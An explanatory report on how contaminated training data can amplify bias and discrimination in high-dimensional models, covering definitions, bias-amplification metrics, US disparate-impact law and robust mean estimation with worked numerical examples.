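# How contaminated training data amplifies bias and discrimination in high-dimensional models

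## Contaminated data, bias and discrimination: what the terms mean

Bias amplification is the tendency of some machine-learning models to treat groups of people more unequally than their training data did. Suppose an employer's past records show that managers rejected 5% of qualified men and 10% of qualified women. A model that learns from those records and then rejects 5% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women has amplified the bias, widening the gap from 5 percentage points to 15. This matters because institutions already act on such predictions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists lending, hiring, pretrial detention, child-maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility among the uses. The terms used to discuss bias amplification come from statistics, computer science and law, which often use the same word for different things.

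### How a model learns from examples

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. Take a lender that wants to predict who will repay. Each past loan becomes one training record: some measurements of the borrower (income, years in the job, existing debts) and a label, repaid or not repaid. Each measurement is a feature, and the number of features is the dimension, d. The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. In the simplest case the formula multiplies each feature x by a weight w and adds up the results:

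score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The training program starts with arbitrary weights. It compares the scores with the known labels, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these two steps many times.

That loop does not distinguish a pattern that reflects creditworthiness from one that reflects where the lender used to do business. If postcode predicts repayment in the records, the model gives it a weight. If postcode also tracks race, it is a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership without naming it. Deleting the obvious markers of group membership does not solve this. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) removed first names and pronouns from online biographies before a model predicted each person's occupation, but some gender bias remained through proxies.

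A high-dimensional model has very many features or parameters, often as many as it has training examples or more. A model with three features is low-dimensional, but text and images usually have far more. One common way of preparing text, the word embedding, turns each word into a point in a 300-dimensional space, as Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* explains, so that words with similar meanings lie close together. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side amounts to 150,528 numbers.

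An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. A straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, will usually miss at least one of three points, but a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through them all, even if one is a typing error. Similarly, if the lender's formula has as many weights as records, and its features do not duplicate one another, it can reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. A smaller model cannot fit them all, so the many correct labels usually outweigh the few wrong ones. Fitting the wrong labels can make predictions about new people worse, though it does not always do so. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) describes a credit model that fits its training data too closely and then does badly on applicants who do not resemble the people in it.

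### What counts as contamination

The statistician Peter Huber supplied the standard definition in the 1960s. He treated a dirty dataset as a mixture of two sources, which Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, write as

P = (1 − ε)X + εN

X is the distribution the modeller wants the model to learn, and N is the source of all other records. The contamination rate ε is the share of records that come from N, and P is the mixture the modeller gets. The records are not labelled by source. In a dataset of 10,000 loans with ε = 0.02, about 200 records come from N.

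The contamination rate can be much higher within one group than across the whole dataset. If 500 of those 10,000 loans went to members of a minority, and all 200 bad records are among them, the contamination rate is 2% for the dataset and 40% for the minority.

In *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, Hopkins and Li (2019) let N be any unknown distribution, so the formula covers random corruption as well as deliberate attack. But the kind of error matters as much as the amount. Emory and Grossman point out that random mistakes in a large dataset tend to cancel out, whereas a miscalibrated sensor pushes every reading in the same direction. Diakonikolas and Kane note that a single outlier can shift an ordinary average by any amount if it lies far enough away. So ε alone does not determine the damage, which also depends on the number of dimensions (discussed later).

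Contamination takes four forms in this report. The simplest is wrong labels, where the person is real but the recorded answer is false. Pretrial risk tools, for instance, often use re-arrest as a stand-in for crime. Mitchell and colleagues observe that if police arrest members of one group more readily, that group will look more criminal in the data, regardless of what its members did. Label errors that systematically disadvantage one group are called label bias.

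Data has skewed representation when some kinds of people appear too rarely or too often, even if every record is correct. For example, a lender learns who repays only from applicants it accepted, so the people it turned away are missing from the data. Planted records are ones that somebody inserted to change the model's behaviour, which security researchers call data poisoning. Recycled model output is text, images or labels from an earlier model that are included in a later training set, along with their errors. The forms overlap, since recycled output can also supply wrong labels.

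Huber's mixture formula fits skewed representation badly because it only adds records and cannot remove them. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but 10% of the data. To produce that dataset by adding alone, one has to start with a correct sample and add an equal number of records from outside the group, so ε = 0.5. Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a stronger model of contamination, in which an adversary may remove records and replace them with others. Under that model, replacing one record in ten is enough, so ε = 0.1. If the group is missing altogether, no ε below 1 works in Huber's model, while the replacement model gives ε = 0.2. The replacement model is more sensible for skew, but whether contamination counts as "small" depends on the model used, since the same dataset can be 10% or 50% contaminated.

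Language model developers also use the term "benchmark contamination", which means that test questions have leaked into the training data, so the model's score overstates its ability. This report doesn't count that as contamination, because the leaked questions may be accurate and fair.

### Is an accurate record of an unequal labour market contaminated?

Real text comes closer than one might expect to mentioning female nurses and male engineers in the proportions in which they exist. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared the gender associations of occupation words with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The associations matched both the direction and the size of the imbalance, and changed with it over the decades.

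Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted a psychological test of association to embeddings from web text. They found European American names closer to pleasant words than African American names were. The same approach also recovered what they call "veridical" information from the same text, facts about how many women work in which jobs. They conclude that prejudice is a kind of bias that people can identify only by its harmful consequences, so no algorithm can remove it unaided.

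As a description, the text is clean, because X is the labour market as it stands, P equals X, and ε is zero. Mitchell and colleagues would say it has no statistical bias, meaning no systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it currently is. If the text is measured against a norm instead, X is the labour market as it would look without unjust barriers, and the text is distorted because it departs from X. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias. They give the example of perfectly measured crime data, which would have no statistical bias but would still be biased normatively, because crime rates reflect, among other things, how a society defines crime.

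Huber's formula gives no way to choose between the two. Diakonikolas and Kane show that two different targets, each with a suitable N, can produce exactly the same P, so even unlimited data would not distinguish them. Their proof concerns bell curves with slightly different centres, but the point applies more generally, and someone has to specify X before anyone can identify contamination.

Whether a model should reproduce the bias in its data often depends on the model's purpose. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a bank whose decisions are biased. A model that forecasts the bank's decisions should reproduce that bias, while a system that helps make them should reflect the world as it ought to be.

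Both answers have problems. The normative answer requires someone to choose the norm. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), a study of the jobs that language models recommend, used an equal spread across occupations as its ideal, but conceded that a society may not need as many architects as teachers. A dataset that departs from the norm also can't be cleaned by deleting false records, because it contains none. The descriptive answer depends on the date, since an accurate record of 1970 doesn't describe 2026 well, and large text collections mix material from different decades. It can also make the status quo look natural. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, give this as their reason for treating US labour statistics as a descriptive baseline and not as an ideal.

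The measured bias depends heavily on the baseline. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, 31% of the hair stylists that SDXL drew were women. That is 61 points below women's actual share of US hair stylists (92%) and 19 points below an even split. Outputs can also skew toward women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had language models write stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men passed that threshold in only 5.

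Labour statistics also differ from training data. If a generator shows a smaller share of women than the workforce contains, it may have amplified a bias in its data, or it may have reproduced photographs that were already more skewed than the workforce. A claim of amplification means little without a stated baseline, so each one below includes its baseline.

### Bias, harm and discrimination

In this report, bias means a systematic difference in a model's outputs or errors between groups. This is close to the definition in the international standard that Emory and Grossman quote, a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups". Statistical bias is broader and is not defined in terms of groups. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022)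 contrast it with random error, which balances out on average.

Neither definition contains a moral judgement. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) reserves "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for the judgement on it. This distinction is useful because some biases do no harm, and designers introduce others on purpose to offset an existing one. Emory and Grossman's claim that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias is too strong. In the crime example, a model could match the world exactly and still give a group worse outcomes for unjust reasons.

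Harm comes in two kinds, allocative and representational, which *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022) describes as unfair distribution of resources and derogatory misrepresentation of a group. Allocative harm means losing something, such as a loan, an interview or release before trial. Representational harm lies in how a group is portrayed, as when an image generator draws almost no female scientists, and it requires no decision about any particular person. One kind can contribute to the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap between their model's success at recognising women's and men's true occupations correlated with the existing gender imbalance in each occupation. A recruiting tool with that flaw would overlook women most in the fields where they are already scarce.

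US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Schwartz and colleagues define disparate treatment as a decision that treats a person less favourably than others in a similar position because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for disparate impact. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a screening tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the threshold.

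Amplified bias will mostly fall under disparate impact, since nobody intends to widen the gap, and US agencies spent 2026 cutting that doctrine back. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a federal credit rule removed it from the main regulation on lending discrimination, effective 21 July. In June the Justice Department declared the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional, arguing that they pressured employers into racial discrimination. Under the department's interpretation, a plaintiff must prove that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and name an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

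The statute is still in force, and private and state-law claims remain available, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact doctrine as one of the few checks on automated hiring, because it tests whether a screening device measures what the job requires. "Discrimination" below covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact, regardless of which one a regulator currently pursues.

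### The argument in four premises

The case that slightly contaminated data can end in discrimination runs as follows:

1. Training data contain small distortions.
2. Large models can enlarge them.
3. The enlarged errors fall on particular groups.
4. Those errors change decisions about people.

The premises are not equally secure. Few people would deny the first, though random distortions that cancel out would do little to help the argument. The second is only a claim about what can happen, so a single experiment is enough to support it. It is harder to establish how often it happens and in which models. The third does not follow from the second, because a model may get worse for everyone. The fourth depends on things outside the model, such as where a lender sets its cutoff. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.6, an error that lowers an applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't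 change the decision, but the same error at 0.65 means the applicant is denied the loan.

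## How bias amplification is measured

Researchers use several measures to test whether large models amplify bias, and two of these measures can give opposite results for the same model.

### Counting who appears with what

The measure that began the field comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. Their model looked at photographs from a collection called imSitu and named the activity and the person doing it. For an activity o and a group g, they count how often the two occur together, c(o, g), and divide by the count for all groups:

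b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

So b(cooking, woman) is the share of cooks who are women. Zhao and colleagues calculate this share from the training labels (b\*) and again from the model's predictions on new photographs (b̃), then average the difference over all |O| activities:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)]

The sum includes only pairs in which the group's training share exceeds 1/|G|, where |G| is the number of groups. With two groups, that cutoff is one half.

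Women were the cooks in 67% of the training photographs of cooking and in 84% of the model's predictions, a rise of 17 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the figures as 33% and 68%, which are roughly the gaps between women's share and men's (67 − 33 and 84 − 16). *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) describes the same result as women going from twice as likely to be the cook to five times as likely. All of these descriptions are correct, but the rise sounds much smaller when given in percentage points than when given as a change in relative likelihood.

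Amplification was also unusually high for cooking. The mean across 212 activities was 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. In COCO, another photograph collection, the mean was 3.6 points across 66 types of object, and about two thirds of them showed some amplification.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in this measure. One is that the cutoff of one half does not account for the ratio of men to women in the data. Men make up about 71% of the people in COCO but appear in only 56% of the oven photographs. Because 56% is above one half, Zhao's measure still treats ovens as a male object. When the model linked ovens more strongly with women, the measure therefore recorded a fall in bias of 0.10.

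Another fault is that the measure tracks only the group above the cutoff. Suppose 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women do some task, and two models each misclassify ten people in ways that link the task more strongly with men. The first predicts that no woman does the task, which raises men's share from 80% to 100%, an amplification of 0.20. The second predicts that every man does it, which raises men's share to only 83% (50 of 60), an amplification of 0.033.

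The remaining fault is that the measure mixes up two kinds of error. Men's share of keyboard photographs rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. The presence of a man may have made the model more likely to predict a keyboard, or the presence of a keyboard may have made it more likely to predict a man. Wang and Russakovsky found the second effect. The model predicted keyboards too rarely in photographs of men, but it labelled 78% of the people with keyboards as men when 70% were.

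### Separating the two directions

Their replacement gives each direction its own score. Let A be the set of groups and T the set of tasks, meaning the things to predict, such as whether someone is painting:

BiasAmp = (1 / |A||T|) Σ [y·Δ − (1 − y)·Δ]

For each pair of group and task, y is 1 if the two occur together more often than chance would produce, P(A, T) > P(A)·P(T), and 0 otherwise. Δ has one form for each direction:

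- group affecting task (A→T): Δ = P(predicted task | group) − P(true task | group)
- task affecting group (T→A): Δ = P(predicted group | task) − P(true group | task)

Suppose a dataset has 40 women, 30 of whom are painting, and 40 men, 10 of whom are painting. A model predicts painting for 36 of the women and 6 of the men. For women, Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. For men, Δ is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, but painting is less common among men than in the dataset overall, so y is 0 and the sign flips. The A→T score is the average of 0.15 and 0.10, which is 0.125.

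Wang and Russakovsky tested both measures by masking the people in COCO photographs. Zhao's score rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if masking had made the model more biased. The directional scores show that the rise came from T→A bias, which increased from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model now guessed gender from the objects. A→T bias fell from 0.001 to −0.005 because the model had fewer gender cues to influence its guesses about objects. The remedies also differ, because a developer can remove T→A bias altogether by not predicting gender.

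*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) points out that a score of zero means the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, which may be very biased. A score of zero can also hide large errors that cancel out. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) found much higher mean amplification with absolute differences than with signed ones. However, absolute differences can't show that a model reduced a bias.

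Scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the training data. Zhao's COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were men. Wang and Russakovsky moved the model's decision threshold until the predicted share matched the true one, and Zhao's score on the test photographs fell from 0.040 to 0.001. A general tendency to label people as men therefore accounted for nearly all of the measured amplification. Retraining the same model from a different random start can also change the score, often with little effect on accuracy. Of the 48 fairness papers that Wang and Russakovsky surveyed, 25 reported a fairness result without error bars.

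### Amplification in balanced data

Both measures fail to detect amplification when the training data are balanced. Suppose half the women and half the men in a dataset are cooking, and a model predicts cooking for 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The model has introduced a 20-point gap. Zhao's measure skips the pair because neither group's share exceeds one half. In the directional measure, y is 0 for both groups, so the two terms are −0.10 and +0.10, which cancel to give a score of zero.

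Such gaps can arise because labels don't record everything in a photograph. If most of the women shown cooking wear aprons and most of the men don't, a model that relies on aprons to recognise cooking will miss more of the men.

*Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) treats it as a failure of the older measures that they returned zero on balanced versions of COCO and imSitu. Hall and colleagues argue instead that a balanced dataset contains no bias to amplify. Their view is consistent if amplifying means multiplying, since any multiple of zero is zero. But if it means that the outputs are more biased than the data, a 20-point gap in the outputs counts as amplification when the data has no gap. This second meaning is more useful to people affected by the predictions.

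An earlier solution, leakage amplification, uses a second model, called an attacker, to predict each person's gender from the first model's outputs. Researchers compare how well it does this with how well it predicts gender from the true labels. If gender is easier to predict from the outputs, the first model has added information about gender. This works on balanced data but does not separate the two directions. Tokas and colleagues propose directional predictability amplification (DPA), which keeps the attacker but scores each direction separately and normalises the result so that it depends less on the choice of attacker. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) adapts the approach to image captions.

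The published version, *DPA*, adds that some other measures cannot detect a reduction in bias. DPA itself gives no separate score for each pair of group and task, so a developer would learn that the model amplifies gender bias, but not that it does so for cooking.

### Excess predictions and error gaps

Leino and colleagues define bias amplification without mentioning groups at all:

B = E[h(x) − y]

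Here x is a person's features, h(x) is the model's prediction, y is the true class, and E denotes the average. Both h(x) and y are either 0 or 1, so B is the share of people the model puts in class 1 minus the share who belong there. On a dataset about drug consumption, 78% of the records belonged to the larger class and B was 0.12, so the model assigned about 90% of them to that class.

A positive B isn't always a defect. If 75% of borrowers repay and the lender's data barely help predict which ones will, the most accurate rule is to predict repayment for everyone, which gives B = 0.25. Leino and colleagues prove that removing this kind of amplification reduces accuracy, and they trace a second, avoidable kind to the way training weights weak features. B also doesn't measure how errors are distributed within groups, so a lender that wrongly rejects ten women and wrongly accepts ten men has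 a B of zero.

The last of the main measures compares error rates. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, asked how much of the accuracy gap between two groups comes from putting them in the same model. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, write the idea as three quantities:

- expected difficulty disparity: EDD = |E R₂(f₂) − E R₁(f₁)|
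- observed difficulty disparity: ODD = |E R₂(f) − E R₁(f)|
- amplification of difficulty disparity: ADD = ODD / EDD

R₁ and R₂ are the errors on each group, f₁ and f₂ are models trained on one group each, and f is a single model trained on both. If the separate models get 10% and 14% of cases wrong, EDD is 4 points. If the shared model gets 9% and 17% wrong, ODD is 8 points, and ADD, the ratio of ODD to EDD, is 2. An ADD above 1 counts as amplification.

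ADD isolates the effect of sharing a model, and it works on balanced data. But a shared model with errors of 30% and 33% would score 0.75, which counts as a reduction in bias, even though it is far worse for both groups. Because ADD uses absolute values, it also doesn't show which group is worse off, and the ratio becomes very large when EDD is close to zero. Separate models also usually have less data to learn from, but Bell and Sagun found that theirs were more accurate on average than the shared one, so the smaller training sets probably did not explain their result.

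Contaminated labels can lower ADD. Subramonian and colleagues trained an image classifier on red and green digits after flipping 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones. The separate model for green digits performed poorly, so EDD was large. The shared model learned from the cleaner red digits and did about equally well on both colours, so ADD was low, indicating a reduction in bias. This reduction is a real benefit of sharing a model, but a low ADD does not mean that the labels were clean.

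### One model, three baselines

Most of these measures subtract a baseline from a figure for the model's output, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose women appear in 35% of an image generator's pictures of some job, compared with 40% of the training pictures of that job and 30% of the people who hold such jobs. The generator amplifies women's underrepresentation relative to the training data but reduces it relative to the labour force.

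| Baseline | Women's share | Model minus baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | −5 points | The model amplified women's under-representation |
| Labour force | 30% | +5 points | The model understates the real imbalance |
| Parity | 50% | −15 points | The model falls well short of equality |

Zhao's formula gives +0.05 when the baseline is the training data, because men's share rises from 60% to 65%, and −0.05 when the baseline is the labour force, where men's share is 70%. It gives no result when the baseline is parity, because neither group's share then exceeds one half. Someone who wanted the pictures to match the workforce could say that the training data under-represented men by 10 percentage points and that the model corrected half of this.

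Only the comparison with the training data isolates what the model added, since the other two gaps may already have been in the data.

The same reversal happens with real models. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in the missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, then scored the same outputs against different baselines. The T→A score was +0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 against English Wikipedia, which was part of the training data, and −0.125 against US labour statistics.

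Even the training data can be the wrong baseline if the comparison is careless. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared to amplify gender bias considerably, but much of the effect disappeared after they accounted for differences between captions and prompts. For example, training captions often state a person's gender, while their prompts did not.

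### Unequal errors and exaggerated associations

A model can make more mistakes about one group without exaggerating any association in its data, and it can exaggerate an association while making equally many mistakes about everyone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, a study of automated scoring of school science answers, give the algebra that connects the two. Let FP be the share of a whole group that the model wrongly accepts, and FN the share that it wrongly rejects. The predicted acceptance rate exceeds the true rate by FP − FN, which is Leino's B calculated within one group. For men and women, the change in the gap is therefore

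amplification = (FP_men − FP_women) + (FN_women − FN_men)

Take 100 men, 50 of them qualified, and 100 women, 30 of them qualified. The gap in the data is 20 points.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men wrongly accepted / rejected | 2 / 2 | 10 / 0 |
| Women wrongly accepted / rejected | 12 / 12 | 0 / 10 |
| Error rate, men / women | 4% / 24% | 10% / 10% |
| Acceptance rate, men / women | 50% / 30% | 60% / 20% |
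| Amplification | 0 | +20 points |

Model 1 rejects 12 of the 30 qualified women, but the amplification measure detects no problem. Model 2 doubles the acceptance gap, but its error rates are equal, so its ODD is zero and it would qualify as a success under ADD.

Wang and Russakovsky found that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is a real case like Model 1. Its amplification between two racial groups was close to zero at almost every threshold, but at every realistic threshold the groups differed widely in how often the tool labelled people who did not reoffend as high-risk.

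The two kinds of finding differ more when the outcome is rare. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, only 3.76% of answers from students still learning English earned a high score. A model that marked down all of those high-scoring answers would add at most 3.76 points to the amplification score, but its error rate on them would be 100%.

Results from different measures, such as a 5-point rise in an association, a B of 0.12 and an ADD of 2, cannot be pooled because they are in different units and describe different faults. Converting the units would not help, because one measure can show bias where another shows none. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found conflicting assessments of the same model on the same dataset, and the assessments also changed with the decision threshold and the definition of the groups. Evidence that larger models make more errors on a minority does not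 establish that they exaggerate stereotypes, and a model that exaggerates stereotypes may still have equal error rates.

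## Why a small distortion can move a high-dimensional estimate far

The second premise, that large models can enlarge small distortions, has some of its clearest mathematical support in robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is bad. The basic result is that a fraction ε of bad records can shift the ordinary average of d features by about ε√d, even if no bad record looks unusual and no single feature's average moves by more than about ε.

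The shift is the straight-line distance between the true average and the estimated one. If the estimate moves by ε in each of d features, Pythagoras's theorem gives a total distance of √(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = √(dε²) = ε√d.

### A worked example with 10,000 features

Suppose clean records have 10,000 independent features, each following the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In Huber's mixture with ε = 0.01, another source supplies 1% of the records, and these bad records have the value 1 in every feature.

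Checking values one at a time would not expose them, because nearly a third of clean values lie further from 0 than 1 does. Checking whole records would not work either. The length of a record, meaning its distance from 0, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Clean squared values average 1, so a clean record has a length of about √10,000 = 100, and nearly all clean records have lengths between 98 and 102. A bad record has a length of exactly 100. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Meets Algorithms*, picture clean data of this kind as a thin spherical shell in which an adversary can place all the bad records. A rule that deletes records far from the centre would delete none of them. (Identical records would be easy to spot as duplicates, but a little random variation in each would fix that and leave the shift almost unchanged.)

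The average of each feature moves by 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Over 10,000 features, the average moves by 0.01 × 100 = 1.

A shift of 1 puts the estimated average a full standard deviation from the true one, because clean data have a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them. The shift is small compared with the records' length of 100, and it would be hard to notice in any single feature. Yet a bell curve centred on the estimated average overlaps with one centred on the true average by only about 62%, even though 99% of the records are clean. With a million features, the shift would be 10 and the two curves would barely overlap.

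The median, the usual remedy for outliers, does not help here. Each feature's median moves by about 0.0127, so the total shift is 1.27, slightly more than the shift in the average. Medians are useful when bad values are extreme. If every bad value were 1,000, the average of each feature would move by 10, while the median would still move by only about 0.0127. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) lists several natural methods whose error can reach the order of ε√d even with unlimited data, including the feature-by-feature median, simple outlier removal and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the records.

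### Systematic and random contamination

The shift is large because all the bad records push in the same direction. Suppose instead that 10,000 of a million records are bad, and that each bad value is +1 or −1 at random. In any one feature, the bad values mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about 100 in either direction. Dividing by a million records gives a shift of 0.0001 per feature, or 0.01 over all 10,000 features. The general formula is √(εd/n), where n is the number of records.

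This is a hundredth of the systematic shift, even though the number and length of the bad records are the same. It is also smaller than the sampling error, which even clean data would have because any finite sample differs a little from its source. Sampling error is about √(d/n), which is 0.1 here.

| Records (n) | Sampling error | Shift from random contamination | Shift from systematic contamination |
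|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 |

Collecting more data reduces the first two kinds of error but not the third. With 10,000 records, the error from systematic contamination is no larger than sampling error. With 100 million, it is a hundred times larger than sampling error and accounts for nearly all of the total error.

Real contamination will often be a mixture of the two. If each bad value has a 55% chance of being +1 and is otherwise −1, this slight lean contributes a shift of 0.1. That is ten times the random shift in a dataset of a million records, and it does not shrink as the dataset grows. A distortion that consistently tends in one direction, as label bias usually does, can therefore add up even if it is not uniform. Typing errors usually have no such tendency.

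### How spectral filtering works

The bad records in the example are obvious from one particular angle. Add up all 10,000 values in a record and divide by 100. For clean records the result follows a standard normal distribution, so it almost never exceeds 5. For a bad record it is 10,000 / 100 = 100. The variance of this sum, which would be 1 in clean data, is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² ≈ 100

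An analyst would not know in advance which sum to calculate, but can find it from the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. In the example, any two features have a covariance of only about 0.01, too weak to attract attention. But each feature covaries this way with 9,999 others, and together these small covariances produce the variance of 100. A standard calculation finds the matrix's top eigenvector, which is the direction in which the data vary most.

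Spectral filtering uses this direction to remove bad records:

1. Calculate the average of the records and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would produce, stop and use the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far out each record lies in that direction, delete the most extreme ones and return to step 1.

Stopping at step 2 is safe because, as Diakonikolas and Kane explain, bad records cannot move the average far without also raising the variance. Suppose a fraction ε of the records moves the average by δ in some direction. Those records must lie about δ/ε away from the true average in that direction, so they add about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. In the example, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, so the bad records add about 100. So if the excess variance is at most λ in every direction, the bad records can have moved the average by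 at most about √(ελ).

This bound does not depend on d. For instance, if the filter stops when no direction has a variance above 1.05, the remaining shift is at most about √(0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02, whether there are ten features or ten million. Some bad records may survive, but only ones that do little damage, such as those with random signs. The filter also removes some clean records, though the theory guarantees that it removes more bad ones.

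Statisticians already knew of estimates with an error of order ε in any number of dimensions, but these were hard to compute. One is the Tukey median, which chooses a point that lies deep in the data from every direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2021) mention no successful use of it on even a moderate-sized dataset with more than six dimensions. Two groups published fast methods in 2016. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) tested a filter on simulated data with 10% contamination and 100 to 400 features. The errors of the plain average, the geometric median and simple outlier removal all grew with the number of features. The filter's error was almost the same as that of an average of the clean records alone.

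Those tests had many more records than features, which is often not true of real data. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) used 500 records with 500 features each and 10% contamination. The plain average had an error of 2.47, close to the ε√d of 2.24, but the original filter had an error of 13.49. In a sample this small, even clean data have a variance of up to about (1 + √(d/n))² = 4 in some direction by chance. The filter treated any variance above about 1.7 as a sign of contamination, so it kept deleting good records until few were left. Raising the threshold to allow for chance cut the error to 1.07, about what the clean records alone would give.

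### Why some error always remains

No method can remove the error entirely, because two different clean sources can produce the same contaminated mixture. With 1% contamination, for example, two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 0.025 can produce the same mixture. Any estimate of the mean will then be wrong by at least 0.0125 for one of them, however much data there is.

For Gaussian (bell-curve) data, the minimum error is therefore of order ε, however many features there are. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives a fast algorithm that achieves error of this order with roughly d/ε² records. In the example, that is 100 million records, which is also enough to reduce sampling error to 0.01. If an adversary can replace records as well as add them, there is evidence that fast algorithms must have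 a larger error, by a factor of about √log(1/ε), or roughly 2 when ε is 0.01.

The minimum error is larger for data with more extreme values. Suppose that 99% of records have the value 0 and 1% have the value 10, so the mean is 0.1 and the variance is about 1. If up to 1% of the data may be contaminated, the analyst cannot tell whether the 10s are real but rare cases, which would make the true mean 0.1, or errors, which would make it 0. When the analyst knows only a limit on the clean data's variance, the minimum error is of order √ε, where ε is the contaminated fraction. For 1% contamination, √ε is 0.1. This matters for fairness because records from a small minority group can look like the 10s in this example.

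Knowing something about the contamination can lower the minimum error. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) studies bad records that are shifted copies of clean ones, as when a faulty sensor adds an offset to some of its readings. If the data are Gaussian, enough records can make the error arbitrarily small, though the number required grows extremely fast once the target error is well below the contamination rate. By contrast, *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) analyses a type of contamination in missing data for which even the best possible method has a contamination error that depends on the number of features, d.

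### From a shifted average to a gap between groups

The results above are not about groups of people. The link to group bias is an inference from them, and it depends on the direction of the shift.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by comparing them with the average past borrower who repaid. If m is that average and x is an applicant's features, the score is m · x, a weighted sum of the features with m as the weights. Contamination moves m by some amount Δ. If a and b are the average features of two groups of applicants, the gap between the groups' average scores changes by

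Δ · (a − b) = |Δ| × |a − b| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the shift and the difference between the groups. Suppose that the groups' averages are 2 apart and the shift has a length of 1. If the shift points along the difference between the groups, the gap in scores changes by 2. If it is at right angles to that difference, individual scores still change but the gap does not.

High dimension therefore allows a small contamination rate to cause a large shift, but it also makes a shift in a random direction unlikely to line up with group membership. With 10,000 features, the cosine for a random direction is typically about 0.01, so the gap would change by only 0.02. The argument is incomplete without a reason why the shift would line up with group membership.

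The most plausible reason is that the bad records come from one group. If the lender wrongly recorded many of group B's repaid loans as defaults, those borrowers are missing from the average of people who repaid. The average then moves away from the features that distinguish group B, including proxies such as postcode, and applicants from group B score lower. Errors spread evenly over both groups would not tend to move the average in this way.

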